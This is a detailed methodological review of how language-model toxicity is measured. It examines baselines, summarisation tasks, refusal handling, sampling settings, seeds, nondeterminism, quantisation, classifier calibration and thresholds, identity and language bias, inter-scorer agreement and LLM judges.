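Kini and colleagues' conclusion that supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples raises toxicity the most depends on their choice of baseline. They compared the average for each training method with one average over all five chat models, although each method started from a different selection of those models. By this comparison, average toxicity under benign prompts rose by 24.2 points on a 0–100 scale with supervised fine-tuning, 13.7 with reinforcement learning and 2.6 with distillation, which trains a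 small model on a stronger one's output. Comparing each reasoning model with the chat model the paper pairs it with gives increases of 18.0, 21.7 and 0.3 points respectively, so reinforcement learning then has the largest increase. Distillation's average change is close to zero, but its individual models ranged from a fall of 17 points to a rise of 12.

### Changing the task to summarisation

A task instruction can change the meaning of a toxicity score as well as its size. Gugg and colleagues ran five chat models on prompts from four benchmarks, with and without an instruction to summarise the prompts. They used 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, 6,541 from ToxiGen, 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and 939 prompts from DoNotAnswer, and kept each benchmark's own type of classifier. The table gives the percentage of outputs that counted as harmful without and with the instruction.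 For DoNotAnswer, which tests whether models refuse, any output that was not a refusal counted as harmful.

| Model | RealToxicityPrompts, toxic | ToxiGen, hateful | DoNotAnswer | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 5.9 → 3.6 | 0.0 → 2.4 | 3.4 → 22.6 | 3.5 → 2.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.2 → 18.1 | 1.5 → 29.0 | 8.0 → 62.5 | 39.0 → 25.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 5.9 → 24.4 | 1.4 → 34.3 | 25.1 → 59.0 | 89.0 → 13.0 |
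| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 0.5 → 17.6 | 0.0 → 19.8 | 2.4 → 44.7 | 17.5 → 11.5 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat | 3.2 → 21.3 | 0.8 → 28.5 | 3.0 → 34.5 | 31.5 → 29.5 |

The paper reports these changes as paired odds ratios. Each model's ratio is the number of prompts whose output was labelled harmful only in the original task, divided by the number whose output was labelled harmful only in the summary. A ratio below 1 means that summarising produced more harmful labels. The ratios ranged from 0.01 to 0.18 on DoNotAnswer and hateful ToxiGen statements. Mistral's ratio on HarmBench was 39, which is consistent with 156 prompts whose output was harmful only in the original task and four whose output was harmful only in the summary. For toxic RealToxicityPrompts, the paper gives a range of 0.03 to 0.26, which would mean an increase for every model, but Llama 2's rate fell from 5.9 to 3.6 per cent.

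Gugg and colleagues interpret the increases as evidence of a blind spot in safety evaluation, since models that look safe when they respond directly become harmful when they summarise. HarmBench is the exception in their account. The wording of the instruction suggests another explanation. Models are told to summarise "without adding, omitting or rephrasing the input", and a faithful summary of an insult has to contain the insult. A model can therefore get a higher toxic rate on RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen by following the instruction.

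The other two benchmarks also fit this explanation. DoNotAnswer counts any output that isn't a refusal as harmful, including "The user wants to know how to forge a prescription", which doesn't help anyone forge one. HarmBench measures whether the model carried out the request, which a summary does not do, so its rates fell. If the outputs mostly repeat or describe the input, that would explain the results on all four benchmarks, including HarmBench, which had seemed to be an exception.

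A summary's toxicity should be compared with that of the text it summarises. Every toxic prompt in RealToxicityPrompts scored at least 0.5 when Gehman and colleagues built the set, so by those scores a model that copied them all word for word would have a toxic rate of 100 per cent. Perspective API now scores many of them lower, so copying would now give a lower rate. Even so, rates of 18 to 24 per cent suggest that four of the models removed much of the abuse. Some of it will still reach the reader, which matters to a company whose product summarises angry emails.

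Changing the task also changed the models' ranking, although all five received the same new instruction. On the toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, Llama 2 tied for the highest rate of the five in the original task but had the lowest when summarising.

### Rewriting the prompts for another setting

Gugg and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite every prompt for four subject areas: finance, sport, social media and chemical engineering. Measured toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts fell in all four. For Mistral on toxic prompts, it fell from 5.9 per cent to 0.9 in finance, 1.8 in sport, 2.7 in social media and 0.5 in chemical engineering. There were roughly 220 toxic prompts, so the number of flagged texts fell from about 13 to between one and six.

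They conclude that specialist vocabulary causes the classifiers to miss toxic text. That is possible, but at least two other causes would produce the same numbers. GPT-4o may have toned the prompts down, since its safety training discourages it from writing abuse. Or the prompts may have remained hostile but used fewer swear words, leading the tested models to write milder text. In either case, the classifiers could be right to flag less text.

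The researchers used Claude 3 Haiku to compare each rewritten harmful prompt with its original, and the rewritten toxic prompts averaged between 4.0 and 4.3 out of 5 for overall quality. This suggests that the rewriting mostly preserved the meaning, but a prompt can keep its hostile meaning and lose the words that provoke an abusive continuation. Two further checks would distinguish between the explanations. Running Perspective API on the rewritten prompts would show whether their scores had dropped, and human labels on a sample of the continuations would show whether the classifier was missing abuse.

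Some of the paper's conclusions about rewriting don't match its rates. It reports a significant increase in harmful labels for neutral ToxiGen statements in finance and chemical engineering, with odds ratios of about 7.2. But under the paper's convention, a ratio above 1 means a decrease, and the rates for all five models in those two areas are 0.0 per cent.

On HarmBench, the effect of rewriting depended on both the model and the subject, so a single average over subjects would hide how each model's results varied. Mistral's rate fell from 89 to 15 per cent in finance but only to 82 per cent in chemical engineering. Llama 2's rate fell from 3.5 per cent to zero in finance but rose to 18 per cent in chemical engineering.

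### Refusals, blanks and repeated prompts

An aligned model sometimes refuses to continue a prompt or returns nothing at all, and the tester has to decide whether those outputs count. Suppose a share $q$ of a model's outputs are refusals or blanks, none of them toxic, and its toxic rate over all outputs is $p$. Dropping them changes the toxic rate to

$$p' = \frac{p}{1-q}$$

so a model that refuses half the time has its toxic rate doubled.

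In a hypothetical run of 1,000 prompts with one continuation each, the base model writes 40 toxic texts and never refuses. The aligned model writes 20 toxic texts, refuses 300 times and returns 100 blanks. If all outputs count, the toxicity rates are 4.0 and 2.0 per cent, so alignment halves the measured rate. If the tester drops the aligned model's refusals and blanks, its rate is 20 out of 600, or 3.3 per cent, and most of the reduction disappears.

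The second calculation also breaks the pairing, because the base model's rate still covers all 1,000 prompts. Dropping the same 400 prompts for both models restores the pairing but favours the base model, because aligned models tend to refuse the most provocative prompts, where the base model wrote most of its toxic text. If only 15 of the base model's 40 toxic texts came from the remaining 600 prompts, its rate falls to 2.5 per cent and the aligned model now looks worse.

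The main toxicity figure should include every output the model produced, with the shares of refusals and blanks reported beside it. This matches what a user would encounter and lets readers see how much of any reduction in toxicity came from the model declining to write. An empty string may mean that the model ended its text at once, that a filter removed the text or that the server timed out. A timeout is missing data, so the tester should run that prompt again. Some scorers return an error for empty text, so a script that skips errors can unintentionally drop blanks.

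Refusals don't always score as harmless. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a small Llama model that refused a request for insults about Asian students and called the user xenophobic and mean-spirited. Perspective API scored this refusal 0.548, just above the usual threshold. The same model complied with another request for insults with a mild remark about the economy, which scored 0.040.

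It can also be hard to tell a refusal from an answer in the wrong format. In a separate test of moral judgement by Kini and colleagues, models had to reply "wrong" or "not wrong" to short scenarios. Under the benign prompt, s1.1-1.5B was counted as refusing every scenario, so its accuracy couldn't be calculated. With five worked examples before each question, its refusal rate was zero. Worked examples are unlikely to eliminate principled refusals, so the first result probably reflects answers that the scoring program couldn't read.

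A provider's policy enforcement can also lead researchers to drop prompts. While Fraser and colleagues were testing GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of ten benchmark questions on that subject. The researchers omitted those questions and ran the remaining tests on 430 prompts instead of 440.

If a model's stored output includes the prompt, its toxicity score can reflect text the model didn't originate. Some generation programs return the prompt and the continuation as one string, while chat services return only the reply. If a tester compares a base model run in such a program with a chat model and stores both outputs unchanged, only the base model's texts will all begin with the prompt. A polite continuation of a toxic prompt could then count as toxic, which would inflate only the base model's toxicity rate. The tester can prevent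 this by using the input's length in tokens to remove it from the start of the output.

Aligned models can repeat the prompt without being instructed to, for example by writing "Here is the completed sentence:" and then the whole sentence. Removing the first few tokens of every text won't reliably remove this repetition. Whether repeating an insult should count against the model depends on the tester's definition of toxicity, but the same rule should apply to both models.

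### Length limits and stop rules

A preamble such as "Here is the completed sentence:" also uses up part of the length limit. With the usual limit of 20 tokens, an aligned model that uses eight on a preamble has only 12 left for anything offensive, while the base model has all 20. A longer limit reduces this difference but gives both models more room for toxic text, so results at 20 tokens and at 150 words aren't comparable.

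If the output limit includes a reasoning model's intermediate steps, the model can reach it before it starts the answer. The program then strips out the reasoning and stores a blank response. Kini and colleagues scored only the final answers, which are what a user sees. They acknowledge that this misses toxic text that appears only in the reasoning.

Base models, by contrast, have not been trained on where a reply should end, so they often continue to the length limit, starting a new paragraph or inventing another speaker. Askell and colleagues used the text "Human:" as a stop sequence, which ends the output when the model begins to write the other person's turn. This works only for models that follow the dialogue format. Cutting every text after its first sentence treats the two models more evenly but misses any abuse that comes later.

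### Temperature and top-p

Temperature controls how often the program picks unlikely tokens. If the model gives token $x$ the probability $P(x)$, then at temperature $T$ the program samples from

$$P_T(x) \propto P(x)^{1/T}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Suppose a neutral word has a probability of 60 per cent and a swear word 2 per cent, so the neutral word is 30 times as likely. At a temperature of 0.7 it becomes about 130 times as likely. At 0 the program always takes the most probable token, so in this example it never picks the swear word.

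Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, removes unlikely tokens. With top-p at 0.9, the program keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 90 per cent and discards the rest. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens. Either setting can make a rare insult impossible, however many samples the tester draws.

These settings therefore change the quantity being measured as well as the noise around it. A fair comparison requires the same settings for both models, but those settings can still affect them differently. Suppose the choice between two words decides whether the response to a prompt is toxic, and the toxic word has a probability of 40 per cent in the base model and 10 per cent in the aligned one. At temperature 0 neither model writes it, so the 30-point difference disappears. If the probabilities are 60 and 40 per cent, the base model always writes it and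 the aligned model never does, so a 20-point difference becomes 100 points.

Gugg and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 at temperature 0 with a limit of 1,024 tokens, but had the four open models sample from their ten most likely tokens with a limit of 256. Part of the gap between GPT-3.5 and the open models may come from these settings, which weakens any ranking of GPT-3.5 against them. The difference in settings doesn't undermine the comparison of one model with itself on two tasks.

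At any temperature above 0, taking more samples per prompt reduces the noise. However, the meaning of some summary metrics, such as the highest score among a prompt's continuations, depends on the number of samples.

### Repeated runs and training seeds

Fraser and colleagues measured how much a safety score varies when nothing important changes. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, each on two sets of ordinary instructions and answers, Dolly and Alpaca, for five passes through the data. They repeated every training run with five random seeds, which determine random parts of training such as the order of the examples. They tested the models at temperatures 0 and 0.7, and ran some of the tests at 0.7 five times on the same model.

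The test was SORRY-Bench, mainly a refusal benchmark, with 440 harmful requests in 44 categories ranging from insults to financial crime and unqualified medical advice. The harmfulness score is the share of requests that a model fulfils, as judged by another language model. A model can fulfil a harmful request in polite language, so these results show how unstable a safety measurement can be, but not how large the error in a toxic rate would be.

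Repeated tests of the same model gave different scores each time, and the spread was generally wider for the fine-tuned models than for the originals. Training seeds added further variation. In the most extreme case, Llama fine-tuned on Dolly for four passes scored either 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. The seed may not account for the whole gap, because the paper presents this case as an example of how seeds and sampling combine at temperature 0.7. Sampling alone on 440 prompts would typically spread five such scores over 0.05 or less, which suggests that the seeds contributed. Luck probably also widened the gap, since it was the largest of many.

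A tester who wants to know whether one released model is less toxic than its base can ignore training seeds, but a researcher who claims that a training method reduces toxicity needs several models trained with that method, each with a different seed. A single model might have had a lucky seed, and running the benchmark on it again can't reveal this.

Temperature had a small and inconsistent effect. Llama's average harmfulness was always higher at 0.7 than at 0, while Mistral's showed no clear difference. Even for Llama, the ranges across seeds overlapped, so a researcher with only one fine-tuned model could have reached the opposite conclusion.

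Fraser and colleagues also report that fine-tuning substantially raised harmfulness in both open models. They describe the original models as instruction-tuned, but the names and links they give are for the pretrained versions. If they did use those versions, part of the increase is less worrying, because a base model often rambles instead of fulfilling a request, and fine-tuning on Dolly or Alpaca teaches it to answer. When they fine-tuned Llama on answers it had written itself, harmfulness stayed much lower. They attribute this to the lack of new content, but it would also happen if those answers taught the model little about following instructions.

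### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical output

On most servers, the same prompt can produce different text from run to run even at temperature 0, which removes random sampling. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, September 2025) traces the cause to the way servers group requests.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. A language model adds long lists of numbers for every token, and adding them in a different order can slightly change the probabilities.

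A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. For speed, the software divides the additions among the processor's cores differently depending on batch size, so the same prompt can get slightly different probabilities at quiet and busy times. This usually has no visible effect, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the text then follows from a different word.

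Thinking Machines attributes run-to-run variation in ordinary inference to changes in the other users' requests that are batched with a given request. Many engineers had blamed processor cores that finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines rejects this explanation because an identical batch of requests gives identical results.

To measure the effect, the company ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 on a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the company used software that always adds numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, generating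 1,000 texts took 42 seconds with this software and 26 seconds without it.

In toxicity testing, the effect adds noise rather than bias, provided that both models run under similar conditions. It should be small for 20-token continuations, since the Feynman texts matched for about 100 tokens, although other prompts may diverge sooner. It matters more for models that write long answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that batch size, GPU count and GPU version can change a model's answers, especially in reasoning models, where a small early difference can lead to a different chain of thought.

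The settings and random seed are therefore not enough to recreate a run, and the stored continuations are the only exact record of what the model wrote. If output is fully deterministic, 25 continuations of the same prompt are identical and contain no more information than one. Testing at temperature 0 suits a product that runs at temperature 0, but it can't measure how often a model would write something toxic at the settings most people use.

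### Quantisation

Quantisation is a much coarser form of rounding that testers use deliberately to fit a model on cheaper hardware. It stores each weight in, say, 4 bits instead of 16. Testers can also quantise the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. Unlike batch effects, quantisation changes the model in the same way in every run, so repeating the test doesn't average out the error.

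If the tester quantises both models in the same way, they share part of the error. But quantisation may damage safety behaviour more than fluency, and a base model has few refusals to lose. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) measures this loss by counting the prompts that a model refuses at 16-bit precision but complies with once the cache is quantised. The count includes these changes even when opposite changes could offset them in an average. Of the study's 1,894 prompts, 450 test for the opposite failure, in which the model starts to refuse safe requests.

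The researchers excluded prompts on which a model behaved inconsistently before quantisation. This keeps chance changes from being mistaken for effects of quantisation. It also removes borderline prompts, where a small numerical change can probably most easily switch the model from refusal to compliance, so the count may understate how often such switches happen in use.

Waldis, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Probing*, suggest a way quantisation could affect toxicity directly. In more than 20 OLMo, Llama and Mistral models, they found evidence that a model writes less toxic text when its internal activity strongly reflects how toxic the input is. If quantisation degrades that information, an aligned model could become more toxic even on prompts it would never have refused. A tester who compares a 4-bit copy of an aligned model with a 16-bit base model could therefore underestimate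 how much alignment reduced toxicity.

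## Automated scoring: how text becomes a toxicity score, and why scorers disagree

Most scorers are models trained on human judgements of toxicity. People labelled a large collection of texts as toxic or not, and a training program adjusted the model until its output came close to their labels. Two scorers can disagree because one is wrong, or because the people who labelled their training data were answering different questions.

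### What each scorer detects

Jigsaw trained Perspective API on 38 million records, according to the 2026 review by Hartmann and colleagues. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on three data sets that Jigsaw released for public competitions. It therefore reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, and its agreement with Perspective about a text is weak evidence that either is right. According to its documentation, Detoxify scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author".

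Other classifiers start from RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that analyzes text rather than generating it. The hate-speech version that Hawkins and colleagues used should not flag insults unrelated to a protected group. ToxiGen-RoBERTa, trained on ToxiGen's statements, should detect veiled hostility that contains no rude words.

Guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, are language models fine-tuned for moderation. The tester supplies a written policy with each text, and the model answers whether the text breaks it. The probabilities of the two possible answers give a score:

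$$s = \frac{P(\text{unsafe})}{P(\text{unsafe}) + P(\text{safe})}$$

Whoever writes the policy then defines toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues note that people track versions of these policies no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked versions of its models. General language models can also act as judges, with the definition and rating scale in the prompt.

Two other classifiers in the toxicity literature, from the DoNotAnswer and HarmBench benchmarks, aren't designed to detect toxic language.

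| Scorer | What it detects | What it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | Text like comments that annotators found rude or off-putting | The text |
| Detoxify | Much the same, learned from Jigsaw's public data | The text |
| RoBERTa hate-speech classifier | Attacks on protected groups | The text |
| ToxiGen-RoBERTa | Hostility towards minority groups, including veiled hostility | The text |
| Llama Guard, ShieldGemma | Breaches of a written policy | The policy and the text or conversation |
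| General language model as judge | Whatever the prompt describes | The prompt, the rating scale and the text |
| DoNotAnswer's Longformer classifier | Whether a reply is a refusal | The reply |
| HarmBench's Llama-2-13B classifier | Whether a reply carries out a harmful request | The request and the reply |

### From labels to a score

Suppose ten people read a comment and seven call it toxic. One common method records the label $y$ as 0.7. The classifier turns the comment into a single number $z$ and squeezes that into the range from 0 to 1:

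$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts the classifier to reduce the loss

$$L = -\left[\,y\log s + (1-y)\log(1-s)\,\right]$$

which is smallest when $s$ equals $y$. The score is therefore an estimate of the share of annotators who would call the text toxic. Some data sets reduce the votes to a single majority label first, and the score then estimates the chance that the majority would say "toxic".

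According to Perspective's documentation, as quoted by a user in Detoxify's GitHub repository, "You are an idiot" might score 0.8, meaning that eight in ten people would find it toxic. On this reading, a score measures how many people would object, not how strongly, so a mild insult that everyone recognises can outscore a threat that half of all readers miss. Google Cloud's *Moderating text* similarly warns that, in another moderation service, "The robot punched me" may score higher than "The robot slashed me up", although the second sentence describes worse violence.

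A score of 0.7 means a 70 per cent chance that a text is toxic only if the scorer is calibrated, meaning that about 70 per cent of the texts scoring 0.7 are toxic. *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection* (Vidgen, Staton and colleagues, 2020) compared raw scores from Perspective and another classifier with human evaluations of tweets and found that they matched poorly.

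Even a perfectly calibrated scorer loses its calibration when the share of toxic text changes. Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores on a collection that was half toxic and half not, as Hartmann and colleagues report from its technical documentation. Suppose the scores were accurate probabilities on that collection, and a tester applies them to text of which a share $\pi$ is toxic. If the toxic and harmless texts are otherwise similar to those in the collection, the probability $p$ that a text with score $s$ is toxic follows from Bayes' rule:

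$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{s}{1-s}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

For a score of 0.7, $p$ is 37 per cent if 20 per cent of the texts in the collection are toxic, and 4.5 per cent if only 2 per cent are. The scorer returns 0.7 in both cases because it scores each text without information about the rest of the collection.

### Where the threshold falls

Jigsaw recommends a threshold of 0.7 instead of the 0.5 common in toxicity benchmarks. A reply in Detoxify's repository also calls 0.7 a good starting point for that classifier, to be raised if false alarms matter more and lowered if misses do, since a higher threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses.

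Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, measured both kinds of error in five commercial moderation services, using four labelled data sets with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts in each. The table gives their results for Perspective. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen hateful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so it doesn't depend on any threshold. Random guessing would give an AUC of 50 per cent.

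| Data set | Harmless texts flagged | Hateful texts missed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments (long news comments) | 3.3% | 20.9% | 97.2% |
| HateXplain (short, explicit posts) | 42.3% | 20.6% | 70.2% |
| SBIC (posts with implied stereotypes) | 21.8% | 55% | 73.9% |
| ToxiGen (machine-written, mostly veiled) | 1.2% | 75.4% | 82.9% |

Perspective does best on news comments, the kind of text it was built for. Its developer, Jigsaw, also released the Civil Comments labels, so Perspective may have been trained on some of those comments. On ToxiGen it missed three-quarters of the hateful statements, but it scored the hateful statement above the harmless one in 83 per cent of pairs (its AUC), so much of the problem there is the threshold. Amazon's service was more accurate on ToxiGen (70.4 against 61.6 per cent) but had a lower AUC (79.2 per cent), so the choice of threshold can determine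 which of two scorers looks better.

For each service, the auditors took the highest score among the categories that fitted the data set, so the error rates in the table don't describe the toxicity attribute alone. In ToxiGen and Civil Comments they kept only texts whose annotators all agreed, which removed the hardest cases. The published miss rate of 33.2 per cent for OpenAI's service on hateful ToxiGen statements also looks wrong, because the service's accuracy of 70.3 per cent and false-alarm rate of 5.6 per cent imply a miss rate of about 54 per cent.

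### Which text the scorer reads

A tester can send the scorer the continuation alone or the prompt and continuation together. The model is responsible only for the continuation, but the continuation can be ambiguous without the prompt. "Should be drowned at birth, the lot of them" is hateful if the prompt named an ethnic group and harmless if it named slugs. Including the prompt resolves the ambiguity, but the score then also reflects any abuse in the prompt, which the model didn't write. Scoring both versions and storing both results takes little extra work and shows how many verdicts depend on the choice.

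The toxicity score of a longer answer can depend on which part is scored. Perspective returns a summary score for the whole text. It can also score each span, usually a sentence, according to Google documentation that ModsysML reposted. HELM used the score of the first span. This should be close to the summary score for a 20-token continuation, which is often only one sentence long, but it misses the abuse in a chat reply that opens politely and turns nasty in the third sentence.

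Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit that its published documentation omits. Hartmann and colleagues report this, citing an earlier study by Talas and Hutchings. The limit does not affect 20-token continuations, but 501 characters is only about 85 English words. If it applied to Kini and colleagues' 150-word completions, Perspective left more than a third of a typical completion unscored. The error would be worse for a tester who scored PolygloToxicityPrompts with prompt and continuation joined. Those prompts average roughly 1,600 characters in English, so Perspective would often have scored only the prompt and given every model the same score.

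BERT-style classifiers such as Detoxify can usually process at most 512 tokens, and software often drops any text beyond that without warning. Splitting long answers into chunks avoids this, but the tester then has to choose between the average and the maximum of the chunk scores. The maximum tends to rise with answer length because each extra chunk is another chance of a high score.

Choosing which text to score can't add context that the text lacks. Perspective scores a sentence without information about who wrote it, whom it addresses or what came before. It can distinguish someone quoting an insult to condemn it from someone using it only by the other words in the text. A guard model or a judge can take the whole conversation as input, which helps with replies but not with web sentences that came without context.

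### Identity terms, dialect and reclaimed slurs

Early versions of Jigsaw's classifier rated harmless sentences as toxic because they named a group. Slides that Jigsaw presented at Data Council list scores from what they call a naively trained model. "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" scored 0.82, and a plain definition of the word "Muslim" scored 0.46. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* attributes these errors to the selection of training comments. Jigsaw had checked that the human labels were accurate, but most of the training comments that mentioned race, religion or gender were toxic. The classifier learned to associate such words with toxicity and applied that association to harmless sentences.

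Later versions of Perspective make this mistake less often. Half of the ToxiGen statements in the 2025 audit are harmless remarks about minority groups, and Perspective flagged only 1.2 per cent of those remarks. Google's moderation service did far worse, flagging 385 of the 400 statements about Jewish people even though 200 of the 400 were harmless.

However, a score can be too high without crossing the threshold. The auditors swapped words for majority groups with words for minority groups in otherwise identical sentences. Averaged over the services, the word "gay" raised the score by 0.24, and the broader label "LGBTQ+" raised it by 0.05. Average scores include all of this error, but toxic rates are affected only when it pushes a text over the threshold.

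The published evidence that toxicity scorers flag African-American English too often is firmer than the evidence on the size of the error. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective flags the dialect disproportionately, as academic classifiers do, which fits the correlation that Gehman and colleagues found in their prompts. In *Lost in Moderation*, two researchers read a sample of the services' errors and sorted them by cause. They attributed 5 per cent of Perspective's false alarms to dialect, and 7 per cent of Amazon's and OpenAI's. These percentages don't show how often the services flag harmless texts in the dialect, because the audit doesn't give the number of such texts.

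In the same exercise, the two researchers attributed 10 per cent of OpenAI's false alarms and 6 per cent of Amazon's to reclaimed language, in which members of a group use a slur for themselves. They attributed none of Perspective's false alarms to this cause, but 23 per cent of them involved slurs in some other way. They also judged 13 per cent of Perspective's supposed false alarms to be hateful and 11 per cent of its supposed misses to be harmless, so part of any measured error rate comes from errors in the data sets' labels.

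Scorers also miss more hate against some groups than against others. On ToxiGen, Perspective's AUC was 90 per cent for statements about women, 73 per cent for those about LGBTQIA+ people and 72 per cent for those about Latinos. The auditors calculated each figure on a mixture of texts about that group and texts about all groups. Friendly words lower Perspective's score even when the message is contemptuous, and "lucky", "protect" and "greatest" were among the words that contributed most to its missing hateful statements.

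### The same text in another language

Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2025) found in *Toxic Bias* that Perspective scored German text much higher than its English translation. They machine-translated German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines and scored both versions in late 2023. The median score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English. At a threshold of 0.7, about ten times as many tweets counted as toxic in German as in English.

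Machine translation may have removed swear words, which would make the English versions milder. Nogara and colleagues found that Italian tweets scored about the same as their English translations, so the translation software doesn't generally tone text down. They also translated Italian tweets into both German and English, so that both versions were translations, and the German ones still scored higher. The scores themselves also look faulty. In a separate sample of tweets from German-speaking countries, more than a tenth of the tweets had one of just ten scores, identical to eight decimal places, while scores from other countries were spread smoothly.

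The paper also argues that the error is largest for the most toxic tweets, because the gap between the two versions' scores has a correlation of 0.9 with the German score. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because, when nearly all the English scores are close to zero, the gap nearly equals the German score and the two would correlate strongly whatever the cause.

Scorers can also miss toxicity in languages other than English. Hartmann and colleagues cite a Hindi insult that scored 0.10 while its English equivalent scored 0.97. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* describes a comment in which a man introduces his story "as a gay man". It scored 0.30 in English, 0.71 in German and 0.05 in French. These examples show that a threshold of 0.5 or 0.7 can flag a comment in one language but not its equivalent in another, though a single example proves little about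 a language.

### How far scorers agree

Gugg and colleagues ran every response in their experiments through four classifiers and measured how often each pair agreed. Plain agreement is a poor measure when toxic text is rare, because two scorers that flag almost nothing will agree almost always. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of texts on which the two scorers agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each flagged texts at random, at its usual rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

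| Pair | RealToxicityPrompts | ToxiGen | DoNotAnswer | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective and ToxiGen-RoBERTa | 0.331 | 0.080 | 0.118 | 0.119 |
| Longformer and HarmBench's classifier | 0.078 | 0.069 | 0.185 | 0.384 |
| ToxiGen-RoBERTa and HarmBench's classifier | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.024 | 0.022 |
| Perspective and HarmBench's classifier | 0.022 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| Longformer and Perspective | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
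| Longformer and ToxiGen-RoBERTa | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.019 | 0.037 |

Most of these low values arise because the Longformer classifier labels anything but a refusal as harmful, including an ordinary completion of an ordinary sentence. Suppose it flags 95 per cent of continuations and Perspective flags 2 per cent. Even if Longformer also flags every text that Perspective flags, kappa is only 0.002. The near-zero values for that pair would therefore arise even if each classifier performed its own task perfectly. The paper instead treats the figures as a sign that automated safety evaluations lack a consensus on what is harmful.

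The two highest values are for pairs of scorers that measure similar things. Perspective and ToxiGen-RoBERTa both detect hostile language, while the Longformer and HarmBench's classifier both detect whether the model complied with a request. Gugg and colleagues suggest shared training data or similar architectures as the reason, but the similarity in what each pair measures explains the pattern at least as well.

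That leaves 0.331 as the best available figure for two scorers of toxic language on RealToxicityPrompts, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.303 to 0.359. The figure is low partly because toxic text was rare in these experiments. The next table shows this effect for two invented scorers rating 1,000 texts. Each scorer flags 80 per cent of toxic texts and 5 per cent of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. Only the share of toxic texts changes.

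| | Half the texts toxic | 2% of the texts toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Both scorers flag the text | 321 | 15 |
| Only one flags it | 208 | 100 |
| Neither flags it | 471 | 885 |
| Plain agreement | 79% | 90% |
| Kappa | 0.58 | 0.18 |

The scorers are equally good in both columns, yet kappa falls by two-thirds. The fall reflects real disagreement. In the right-hand column each scorer flags 65 texts, of which 16 are toxic and 49 are false alarms, and the other scorer flags only 15 of the same 65. When toxic text is rare, even decent scorers flag mostly different texts. Kappas from two prompt sets therefore can't be compared unless the sets have similar shares of toxic text, and the four counts behind kappa are more informative than kappa alone.

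### Language models as judges

A language model used as a judge can apply whatever definition the tester writes, but its ratings also depend on how the tester asks for them. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) measured this with 521 sentences of varying toxicity. Grok 4.1 wrote the sentences, and 15 people rated each one from 1 to 7. The study combined ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, with three prompts of increasing detail and four rating scales to make 120 judges.

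On average, a judge's mean rating was 0.16 points away from the human mean, which is small on a seven-point scale. Errors on single sentences were larger, averaging more than half a point for 83 per cent of the judges, but they partly cancelled out in the mean.

The rating scale made the most difference. Judges that used a scale from −3 to 3 rated sentences 0.31 points too high on average, perhaps because they took 0 to mean "neutral" rather than the middle of the range. Changing the scale alone moved a judge's average by up to 0.93 points, or about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. The differences among the other scales averaged only 0.07 points. A longer prompt with worked examples and a description of each rating reduced the average bias from 0.21 to 0.12 points.

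Swapping the model changed the average by up to 0.53 points, and no model was reliably the best. Six models ranked first in at least one of the twelve combinations of prompt and scale. GLM-5.3 ranked first in four and ninth in two. Averaging the ratings of three models reduced the deviation from the human ratings by 35 per cent, so using a small panel is better than searching for the single best judge.

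Vaugrante and Hagendorff also conclude that judges are much more reliable than classifiers, because Perspective rated the sentences 0.82 points too low and Detoxify 1.03 points too low. The comparison is unfair to the classifiers because the people and the judges rated how toxic a sentence was, while a classifier's score estimates how likely readers are to call it toxic. The researchers rescaled the classifiers' scores linearly from 0–1 to 1–7, so that 0.5 became 4. A tester could remove much of that gap by fitting a curve from scores to human ratings on a few hundred sentences. The result still shows that a raw Perspective score is not a severity rating.

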